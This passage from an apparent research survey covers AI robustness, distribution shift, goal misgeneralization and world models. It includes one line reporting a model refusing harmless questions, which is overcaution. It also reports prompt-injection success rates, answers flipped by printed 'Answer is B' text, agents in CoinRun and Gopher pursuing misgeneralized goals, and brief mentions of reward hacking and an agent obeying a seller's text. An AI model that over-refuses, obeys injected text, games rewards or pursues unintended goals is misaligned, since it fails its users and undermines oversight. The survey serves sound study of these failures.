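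Within a model family, the more capable model often resisted attacks better. Attack success was 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Only Haiku had reasoning turned on, so reasoning does not explain this order. In a separate test of attacks that had already worked on at least one model, 30% succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without. The benefit of reasoning may be larger than this gap, since some of those attacks came from people who had targeted the reasoning version.

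More recent figures show a similar pattern within one model family and a much larger gap between developers. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, that chance was 20.0% for Sol, the most capable model, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. For Claude Opus 5, it was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for its predecessor. Sol was almost level with GPT-5.5, which had a rate of 20.8%.

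## Unfamiliar data, misleading cues and goals that fail to carry over

Distribution shift can make a model fail even when nobody is attacking it. Larger models usually make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar data, largely because they make fewer mistakes in general. Size helps much less when a model has learned to rely on a misleading cue, or when its training did not determine which goal it should learn.

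### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 trained models on ordinary and shifted data. In most tests, the models' accuracy on shifted data rose with their accuracy on ordinary data, close to a single line, although existing theory allowed models with equal accuracy on ordinary data to differ widely on shifted data. One test used CIFAR-10.2, a new set of photographs collected in much the same way as CIFAR-10. Among 1,060 models, accuracy on the original photographs accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the new ones, after a standard transformation stretched the scale near 0% and 100%. Changing a network's size or training time moved it along the same line.

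A model can therefore score higher on shifted data simply by being better at the task. To separate the two, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on ordinary data, and acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted data. The function β gives the accuracy on shifted data that the line predicts from a model's accuracy on ordinary data.

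Suppose a company tests spam filters on English email and then on the Portuguese email of its Lisbon office. For ordinary filters, the odds of a correct answer in Portuguese are a third of what they are in English. A filter that is right 75% of the time in English has odds of 3 to 1, so in Portuguese its odds are 1 to 1, and it is right 50% of the time.

| Filter | English | Portuguese | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
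|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 75% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Large | 90% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Small, more varied training data | 75% | 60% | 50% | +10 points |

The large filter makes half as many mistakes in Portuguese as the first small one, so the Lisbon office should prefer it. Its accuracy also drops less between English and Portuguese, by 15 points instead of 25. But its effective robustness is zero, because any ordinary filter with 90% accuracy in English would do equally well in Portuguese. Only the third filter does better in Portuguese than its English accuracy predicts, though it is still a worse choice for Lisbon than the large filter.

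Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers and found that only more varied training data raised effective robustness on several natural shifts. The gains were small: the best of the highly accurate networks gained one or two points, and one network trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness. On a test with neighboring video frames, adversarial training raised effective robustness by 6.7 points on average, but the adversarially trained networks still got fewer of the difficult frames right than comparable ordinary networks.

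In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers of different sizes on generated pictures to which they gradually added snow, fog or a cartoon style. They scored each classifier by how much accuracy it lost compared with AlexNet, a network from 2012, so a lower score is better. Among five sizes of a transformer called DeiT3, the score improved from 0.747 for the smallest to 0.582 for the largest, though not at every step. Dünkel and colleagues attribute part of this improvement to the larger models' higher accuracy on unaltered pictures. The training recipe made a bigger difference than size. With the same training images and about the same number of parameters, a model trained with an older recipe scored 0.926, while one trained with DeiT3's recipe scored 0.610.

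### When ordinary accuracy is a poor guide

A model's accuracy on familiar data does not always predict its accuracy on unfamiliar data. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images used to test whether classifiers can detect tumors. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored between about 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 95% on images from a new hospital. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so a network can learn details that are useful only for the hospitals in its training data.

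*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the models that do best on ordinary data do worst on shifted data.

Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko found signs of this in real data tables on subjects such as weather and flight delays (*On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, 2026). They trained 95,700 networks with roughly 10,000 to 10 million parameters. On ordinary test data, larger networks did better on almost all of the eight datasets, and their advantage grew with the amount of training data. On shifted data, which mostly came from later periods, about 100,000 parameters were enough for the best performance on most datasets.

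The data used to choose between models also mattered. When Rubachev and colleagues tuned networks on ordinary data, adding training examples beyond about a million kept improving performance on ordinary data but worsened it on shifted data for several tasks. Tuning on shifted data generally prevented this. A developer who tests only on ordinary data could therefore train a larger network and see an improvement that disappears in use. However, these networks are far smaller than language models, and the result may not extend to them.

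### Waterbirds: how extra capacity can entrench a cue

Waterbirds is a set of pictures made by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In about 95% of the training pictures, waterbirds appear over water and landbirds over land, so the classifier can usually get the right answer from the background alone. Researchers detect reliance on the background by measuring worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst.

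The background is informative, so it is unsurprising that classifiers learn to use it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that relying on a misleading cue can improve performance as long as the data do not change.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) asked in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* whether larger models rely more on such cues. They used reweighting, a common remedy that makes each of the four combinations of bird and background count equally in training.

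Suppose there are 1,000 training pictures, and the background is misleading in 50 of them. The birds are sometimes hard to make out, so a rule based on the bird gets 10% of the pictures in every group wrong, or 100 in total. A small network cannot memorize the exceptions, so it has to use one rule or the other. Because of the reweighting, the 50 misleading pictures count as much as the other 950. The background rule then has a weighted error of 50% and the bird rule only 10%, so the small network learns the bird rule.

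A large network can memorize every picture that its rule gets wrong, so it can reach zero training error whether it uses the background rule or the bird rule, and reweighting becomes less effective. Training tends to favor the solution that requires less memorization. The background rule leaves 50 pictures to memorize and the bird rule leaves 100, so the large network learns the background rule. Memorizing those 50 pictures does not help it classify a new waterbird on land.

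Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model, in which memorizing more examples takes larger weights. The squared size of the weights the model needs grows at most with the number of misleading examples if it uses the misleading cue, and at least with the total number of examples if it ignores the cue. Training tends toward small weights, so the model uses the cue when misleading examples are rare enough.

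Their experimental results were consistent with this. On Waterbirds, larger models had a lower average error, but those large enough to fit every training picture had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%, compared with 26.6% for the best small model. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to more than 60% for large ones. The large networks did worst on blond men, who were rare in the training data.

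The harm came from a particular combination of size, data and training method. When Sagawa and colleagues discarded pictures until all four groups were equally common, larger models did better on the worst group, even though less than 5% of the original data remained. Without any rebalancing, models of every size did badly. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that enlarging a model under ordinary training generally left worst-group error unchanged or reduced it, and that larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds. The 2020 result is therefore a warning about reweighting large models and doesn't establish that size makes misleading cues worse in general.

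### Discriminative and generative classifiers

Changing what a classifier learns to predict may help more than making it larger. The classifiers above are discriminative, meaning they learn p(y | x), the probability of a label y given a picture x. Once the network can label most of the training pictures correctly from the background, little error remains to make it learn about the bird. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the whole picture given the label, so it has to learn about the bird as well as the background. It then chooses the label for which p(x | y)p(y) is highest.

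Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative image classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, they added noise to it and checked which label helped the model remove the noise most accurately. They repeated this with at least 100 samples of noise per picture, so the method is slow.

The table compares the generative classifiers with standard discriminative ones. FMoW contains satellite photographs, and CivilComments contains online comments that a classifier has to label as toxic or not. Shifted accuracy is the accuracy on the new hospital for Camelyon17, on the worst-performing region in later years for FMoW, and on the worst group for the other datasets.

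| Dataset | Discriminative, ordinary | Discriminative, shifted | Generative, ordinary | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Li and colleagues also enlarged the discriminative image classifiers, from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. The larger models did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW only the step to ResNet-101 helped. The researchers conclude that model size does not explain the generative classifiers' advantage, but that is too confident for images. ResNet-152 has little more than twice the 26 million parameters of ResNet-50, far fewer than the generative classifier's 395 million.

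The text experiment is more convincing because the two classifiers were exactly the same size. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 61.4% for the generative classifier and 35.7% for the discriminative one. But the generative classifier was about 12 points less accurate on ordinary comments.

Generative classifiers showed effective robustness on CelebA and CivilComments, meaning that they were more accurate on shifted data than their accuracy on familiar data would predict. On Waterbirds, where the improvement was large, and on FMoW, they were more accurate on both kinds of data but followed the same trend as discriminative classifiers. Enlarging the generative classifiers helped on FMoW and CivilComments, but on Camelyon17 a model did significantly better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times its size.

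Generative classifiers do not cope better with every shift either. When Dünkel and colleagues tested a diffusion classifier on pictures with added snow or a cartoon style, it lost 10.6 points of accuracy on average, compared with 7 for a standard transformer. Modeling the whole picture has no obvious advantage when snow hides part of the object.

### Recent models: accurate but inconsistent

An accuracy score can hide answers that change for no good reason. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about pictures, altered the pictures slightly, and counted how often the models changed their answers. The most disruptive alteration was a line printed on the picture, such as "Answer is B", which always named an option the model had not chosen.

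The table gives the results for four sizes of Qwen3-VL on two tests, MMMU (questions from many academic disciplines) and SEEDBench (general visual questions).

| Parameters | Changed answer, MMMU | Changed answer, SEEDBench | Accuracy before alteration, SEEDBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 25.4% | 19.2% | 61.7% |
| 4 billion | 48.8% | 27.0% | 65.4% |
| 8 billion | 38.5% | 19.6% | 65.7% |
| 32 billion | 39.3% | 34.3% | 44.1% |

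Every larger model changed its answer more often than the smallest, but the rate did not rise steadily with size. On SEEDBench, the 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer only slightly more often than the smallest. Wani and colleagues link the largest model's low accuracy to their scoring method and do not rely on that model for their conclusion.

A printed answer resembles a prompt injection more than an unfamiliar picture. Larger models may simply read the text better and be more inclined to follow it. Random text in the same place changed only 6.4% of the smallest model's answers on SEEDBench, so the content of the message mattered. A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the printed answer was sometimes correct.

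Reading ability cannot explain the results for Gemma-3, though. On SEEDBench, rotating the picture changed 17.3% of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers and 25.9% of the 12-billion-parameter model's. Shifting the picture sideways by a few pixels changed 9.7% of the smaller model's answers and 14.5% of the larger model's. The larger model's answers changed more often even though it was more accurate on the original pictures.

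A model's accuracy can stay almost the same when some of its answers change, because newly correct answers partly offset newly wrong ones. In nearly 28,000 trials with sideways shifts, the smallest Qwen model lost 694 correct answers and gained 618. Its accuracy fell by only about 0.3 points, so it would look almost perfectly robust on a plot of ordinary against shifted accuracy.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency in 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as names, word order or layout. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But they solved an average of only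 86% of families when all 16 attempts, four at each question, had to be correct.

If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors independently, it would get all 16 attempts right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a family of four, it usually failed only one. This suggests that the model had the necessary ability but a small change disrupted it.

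Kelly and colleagues compared product tiers rather than parameter counts, so their results cannot isolate the effect of model size. Higher tiers were usually more consistent. One exception was Google's mid-tier Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 85.8% while the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, although the margins of error overlap. Another was Claude Opus 5.5, which scored lower than the lower-tier Claude Sonnet 5.5, largely because it refused some harmless questions.

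Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score from 55.1% to 97.5% on math and symbol tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models had the same weakness with altered photographs.

### When the skill carries over but the goal does not

An agent can also handle an unfamiliar environment competently while pursuing the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a simple platform game. They trained an agent with a reward for reaching a coin, which always lay at the far right end of the level. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it often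 ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The end of the level was a misleading cue here, like the background in Waterbirds. In training, "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor the intended goal. The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, so this was not reward hacking, unlike the case of the shopping agent that earned a reward for any completed order. The failure became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels.

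In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues describe a similar failure in a language model. They gave Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, example conversations in which an assistant asks for the values of two unknown variables and then works out a sum. When a new sum contained no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question before answering, such as what the value of 6 was. It could do the arithmetic, but it had learned to always ask first. Every example contained unknowns, so none showed that it should ask only when necessary.

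*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a possible remedy: concentrating training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. If a few levels have the coin somewhere unusual, an agent that runs to the end does badly on those levels and so trains on them more. In simple grid worlds, this method made the failure less common than training on randomly chosen levels did, but did not always prevent it.

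These studies varied the environment, the examples or the training method, but not the number of parameters, so they provide no direct evidence about the effect of size. If the coin is at the end of every training level, the training data doesn't show whether the designer meant the agent to get the coin or reach the end, and adding parameters can't change that. If the coin is somewhere else in a few levels, a larger network could plausibly do better or worse than a smaller one. It might learn the intended goal from fewer of these levels, just as larger text classifiers needed fewer attacked examples to learn a defense. Or it might memorize these levels as exceptions, as the large models did with the misleading pictures in Waterbirds, and keep running to the end everywhere else.

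## Why robust agents need a world model, and whether larger models have better ones

An agent that keeps making good decisions after enough different changes to its environment must have learned what causes what in that environment. This is a mathematical result that holds regardless of how the agent was trained. Larger models often predict their environments more accurately, especially varied ones such as online shops. But a model can predict well from an incoherent picture of the world, and better predictions do not always produce better plans.

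### Causes and correlations

An AI system might advise a hospital on which patients need antibiotics. In its training data, fever and infection usually occur together. This pattern fits infection causing fever and fever causing infection equally well, and the system can predict infections from fevers without representing which causes the other. Then a ward starts giving every patient a drug that lowers fever. If infection causes fever, a normal temperature on this ward is no longer good evidence that a patient is uninfected, whereas if fever caused infection, the drug would prevent infections. To advise this ward well, the system has to represent which causes the other.

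A causal model contains this information. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use a kind called a causal Bayesian network. It is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any overall situation:

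P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | causes of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | causes of vₙ)

To predict what the fever drug does, we replace the factor for temperature and leave the others unchanged, a calculation we can't do from a table of correlations.

Richens and Everitt measure an agent's competence by its regret, δ, which is the gap between the best possible expected score and the agent's. If the best policy on a ward would average 10 and the agent averages 9.5, its regret is 0.5.

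Their theorem concerns an agent whose regret stays below some limit across a large family of distribution shifts. These shifts include fixing any variable at a chosen value, transforming its values, hiding some of the agent's inputs, and any random mixture of these changes. An investigator who knows how decisions are scored can use the agent's decisions under all these shifts to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score, including variables the agent never observes. The reconstruction is exact when regret is zero, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret when regret is small.

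The agent in the theorem knows which shift has happened. This makes the result stronger, because coping with a known shift is easier than coping with an unknown one. An agent that doesn't know the shift needs at least the same knowledge.

### How choices reveal a probability

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose treating an infected patient is worth 4 points more than waiting, and treating a healthy patient is worth 1 point less than waiting. An investigator who can see only the agent's decisions wants to know p, the probability of infection on a ward where nobody receives a certain preventive drug.

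The investigator describes a mixture to the agent. With probability q, the patient comes from the ward without the drug. Otherwise, some intervention has made sure that the patient has no infection. The expected benefit of treating is then

q[4p − (1 − p)] − (1 − q) = 5pq − 1

The agent should wait when q is small and treat once 5pq exceeds 1. If it switches at q = 0.4, then p, the probability of infection, must be 1/(5 × 0.4) = 0.5. The investigator then repeats the test for a ward where everyone receives the drug. If the agent now switches at q = 0.8, the probability of infection there is 0.25. The investigator can therefore infer from the agent's decisions alone that the drug halves the risk of infection.

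The full proof applies this method to one variable at a time, working backward from the variables that directly affect the score to their causes. An agent with some regret may switch slightly early or late, which makes the estimates less accurate and can hide weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also ran the method on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments and recovered the underlying models.

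In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a theorem about control systems showing that some optimal controller acts as a fixed function of the system's state. The theorem is often cited as proof that any good controller must contain a model of what it controls, but Richens and Everitt point out that it doesn't establish this, because the function could be the same action in every state.

The new theorem is also limited to decisions, such as diagnoses, that do not change the facts used to score them, and it excludes tasks where one decision is best whatever the environment is like. It assumes the agent is robust to a family of shifts that includes changes to every relevant variable, which is extremely demanding. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would have learned some causal knowledge, but less than the full model. We therefore cannot infer from good scores on a few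 shifted test sets that an agent has learned a complete causal model.

### Many goals in one environment

An investigator can also learn what an agent knows by keeping the environment fixed and changing the goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) did this in *General agents contain world models*, for agents whose actions do change their environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. They also assume that taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a probability P that never changes. These transition probabilities are a world model because they are enough to simulate the environment.

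Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, where n is the goal's depth. The agent's failure rate is δ, which means its chance of achieving any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Suppose an online shop's payment page loads with a probability of 0.7 when an agent clicks "checkout" in the cart. The investigator does not know this probability. The agent can always return to the cart and try again. The investigator lets the agent choose between two goals for its next ten attempts: the page must load at most k times, or it must load more than k times. The agent has to show its choice with its first click, for example on "help" for the first goal or "home" for the second. It cannot affect how often the page loads, so it should choose the more likely outcome.

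| k | Page loads at most k times | Page loads more than k times | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

As k rises, an optimal agent switches goals at 7, so the investigator estimates the probability at 7 in 10. Any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch. With 100 attempts, that range would be about one percentage point wide. The estimate is less precise for a less competent agent. If δ is 0.5, the agent may choose a goal it is only half as likely to achieve as the better one, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

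Richens and colleagues prove that the investigator's estimate, P̂, always satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For nearly optimal agents and deep goals, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. Each attempt at the checkout counts as two steps, so a goal with an opening click and ten attempts has depth 21.

With P = 0.7, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 satisfies the same bound if it can handle goals of depth 901. So even an agent that falls far short of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals.

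The bound is much weaker for rare events. If the shop double-charges one purchase in 1,000, the same agent with a failure rate of 0.1 could be wrong about that probability by about 0.005, five times its true value. The agent could therefore treat a double charge as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard of competence. Rare outcomes can be the most harmful, so a model that satisfies the bound may still be unsafe to rely on.

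Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Roughly, it only needs to know which action is most likely to work, and that action is the same whether two buttons work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%.

Real agents rarely meet a guarantee that covers every goal. To see how much this matters, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's bound was useless. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The result is encouraging, but an environment with 20 states is far simpler than the web.

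Handling new goals also takes less knowledge than handling new environments. For example, if a "low stock" label and a higher price always appear together in a shop, an agent only needs to know that to pursue any goal there. But if the shop removes the label, the agent needs to know whether the label caused the higher price, and it can't learn that from the transition probabilities.

### Agents that have to work out where they are

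In both theorems, the investigator tells the agent which environment or goal it faces. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that knows its goal but has to infer from experience which environment it is in. Any knowledge it has of the environment therefore has to be in its memory.

Two shops might have identical cart pages. In one, the left button orders standard delivery and the right button orders express delivery for 30 dollars more. In the other, the buttons are reversed. An agent cannot tell from the current page which button to click, so an agent that does well in both shops must remember something from earlier pages.

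Yamin and colleagues prove this and calculate how different the memories must be. If the agent always reaches the cart page and loses at most $3 on average in either shop, its memories in the two shops must differ by at least 1 − 3/30 − 3/30 = 0.8, on a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (never alike). Someone who saw only the agent's memory could guess the shop correctly at least 90% of the time. This calculation ignores discounting, which gives less weight to later costs.

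An agent can tell two shops apart without fully knowing how either one works. A second theorem shows that if the agent's memory is also good enough to predict how well each action would serve a rich set of simple, one-step goals, then it contains an approximate model of what happens next after each action. Yamin and colleagues illustrated both theorems in a small grid world. They also credit Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending the original causal theorem to sequences of decisions that change the environment, which removes one of its main restrictions.

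### What a world model does not guarantee

Although robustness requires a world model, an agent can have a world model without being robust. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model contains enough information to work out good decisions after a shift, but an agent can have this information and plan badly, or not use it at all. For example, an agent might correctly represent that a line of text came from a seller and still obey it. The 2025 theorem likewise shows that the agent's policy contains a model, but not that the agent plans with it.

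An agent with a world model does not necessarily have good goals either, because it can use the same causal model to pursue any objective defined on the same variables. In the earlier case, the agent knew that the kettle was sold out and ordered a different one.

The theorems imply that an agent without an accurate model must fail on some of the shifts or goals they cover, even if it does very well on the usual tests.

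### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The true map has 4,580 intersections. The trained models proposed a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two points. Their internal activity also seemed to encode the taxi's current location.

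But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the models' routes, it looked little like Manhattan. It had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models' route-finding also broke down when the researchers added detours. A model could do well on ordinary rides without a coherent map, but a detour took it to places where the map's errors mattered.

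A simple game shows why the share of legal moves is a poor test of a world model. Players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 disks, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. A difference between two boards may not affect which moves are legal until hundreds of turns later.

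Vafa and colleagues therefore compared whole sequences of moves. If two taxi rides end at the same intersection, a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. If they end at different intersections, it should identify the continuations that are possible from only one of them. Models that looked nearly perfect by the usual measures did badly on these tests in navigation, Othello and logic puzzles.

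In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's learning carries over to new tasks. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a few examples of the force on a planet. A model that had learned Newton's laws should have needed little further training to predict this force, but the transformer's predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for different samples of solar systems.

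The method, an inductive bias probe, tests how a model learns new tasks, whereas ordinary probes read facts out of a network's activity. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions when the data allow several. The researchers repeatedly train a model on small, invented tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world. They then check whether the model gives matching answers for inputs with the same state and different answers for inputs with different states. In Othello, models tended to group boards by which moves were legal next, even when the boards differed. Models that did better on the probe also did better when trained for new tasks that depended on the true state.

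Newton's laws failed to emerge even in a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, and *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes this to inductive bias. Kepler could predict orbits by fitting ellipses, long before Newton explained them with forces, so accurate prediction alone does not favor Newton's solution. For a model to learn that solution, something in the network or its training has to favor it. If this is right, adding parameters or more data of the same kind might improve the model's predictions without leading it to learn the laws.

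### What changes with size

Size could still help when an environment has too much detail for a small network to learn. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to simulate five text environments by predicting how each would respond to an agent's next action. ALFWorld (a household), SciWorld (a science laboratory) and TextWorld (a text adventure) have fairly fixed rules. WebShop is an online shop, and StableToolBench simulates responses from a wide range of software tools.

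The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. To measure consistency, Li and colleagues let agents act inside the simulator and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' success rate when they acted in the real environment from the start. The last column shows how accuracy changed across sizes of Qwen2.5.

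| Environment | Responses predicted exactly | Consistency | Benefit of more than about 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 0.96 | Marginal |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 0.91 | Marginal |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 0.92 | Marginal |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 0.67 | Steady gains |
| StableToolBench | 48.9% | Not tested | Steady gains |

The accuracy for TextWorld is an underestimate because correct predictions in different words counted as wrong. The amount of training data had a similar effect to model size. In the three environments with fixed rules, accuracy leveled off after about 20,000 recorded sessions. Accuracy on WebShop kept improving up to about 70,000 sessions, and accuracy on StableToolBench was still improving at 160,000.

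Training on the environment mattered more than general capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples but no further training, predicted 77.0% of ALFWorld's responses and 56.7% of WebShop's, far fewer than the small trained model did. It also mattered which agents produced the training sessions. When all the sessions came from GPT-4o, the SciWorld simulator was unreliable for a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, which took actions that GPT-4o rarely tried. Using the same number of sessions from four different agents raised consistency for GPT-4o-mini from 0.49 to 0.81 but lowered it for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.87 to 0.75.

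Unlike the taxi models, the ALFWorld simulator still worked well when conditions changed. Agents succeeded about as often in the simulator as in the real environment, even with new layouts and types of room. This suggests that the simulator had learned more than particular floor plans, but similar success rates do not establish that its picture of each house was coherent.

*MIRA* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison of five sizes of video model, from 100 million to 5 billion parameters, all trained with the same data and recipe. The models generate video of Rocket League, a game in which cars play football, from the commands of four players. To test whether the models tracked the game's physics, the researchers trained a linear probe to read the ball's position from each network's internal activity. The probe's error fell with each increase in size, from 2,130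 in the game's units of distance for the smallest model to 1,448 for the largest, with the biggest drop between 100 and 300 million parameters. Video quality also improved with size but leveled off, and was about the same at 2.5 and 5 billion.

Increasing the number of parameters fiftyfold reduced the probe's error by about a third. Larger networks usually have wider layers, which give a linear probe more numbers to work with, so some of that reduction may not reflect better knowledge of the game.

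Video quality is a poor substitute for such tests. In a separate experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues varied the amount of distinct training data while keeping compute fixed. Beyond a minimum, more data did not make individual frames look better, but it continued to improve how faithfully the video followed the players' commands. Even the finished system makes errors because of gaps in its data. For example, an untouched ball tends to start rolling toward a goal, because the ball rarely lies still in recorded games.

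For an agent, the more important test is whether a better world model leads to better actions. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained world models on ordinary internet videos, which have no labels for the actions they show. One network compares the frames before and after a change and summarizes the difference in a short code, called a latent action. A second network predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and this code. To prevent the code from containing the whole next frame, the researchers limited it by adding noise, keeping most of its values near zero, or allowing only a fixed set of codes. They then trained a small controller to translate a robot's commands into these codes, so a planner could use the world model to move a robot arm.

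Garrido and colleagues tested the effect of size on the first two versions. Larger models predicted the videos better in both, but planning improved with size mainly in the version with noisy codes. Longer training gave the clearest improvement in planning, while more data had no clear effect. Better prediction also didn't always go with better planning when they compared codes that carried different amounts of information. Among the noisy versions, the best planner produced the worst predicted videos of the robot.

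Garrido and colleagues suggest that the actions in the planning tests may be too simple to show the benefits of a better model. Moving an arm to a nearby point takes only a few steps and depends on a small part of the scene, whereas the prediction score covers everything in the video. A larger model could improve that score by better predicting people and backgrounds that don't affect where the arm should go.

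## From stored information to a chosen action

Better predictions help an agent only if they affect what it does. To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers change that information inside the network and check whether the output changes. In a small network trained on the board game Othello, the moves changed almost exactly as they should. Language-model agents use information less reliably. One sometimes walked into walls that it could correctly describe, and small ones often repeat a call just after being shown that it failed.

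### Why a successful probe does not show use

Researchers train a probe after training the network, so a shopping agent might never use the information about its cart that a probe can read.

*Probing Classifiers* describes two experiments that support this concern. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on examples that all had the same value of some linguistic property. The property could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to read it from the networks' activity. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activity by repeatedly training a linear probe and deleting what it found. Removing a property that probes could read easily did not always harm the model's predictions much.

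An intervention directly tests whether a network uses the information a probe detects. A researcher runs the shopping agent on a page with an empty cart, changes the network's internal activity until the probe reads "not empty", and lets the network finish without changing the page. If the agent now clicks "checkout" instead of "add to cart", and a random change of the same size doesn't have that effect, the agent was using the information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, then confirming those hypotheses by other means, such as interventions. If the intervention doesn't change the agent's click, the result is harder to interpret, because the edit may have missed the place where the network stores the information it acts on.

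### Othello-GPT: editing the board changes the move

In Othello, two players place black and white disks on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disk in a straight line between the new disk and another of the player's own. The trapped disks change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of squares, not the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time. Another version did nearly as well after the researchers removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so memorized games cannot explain the result.

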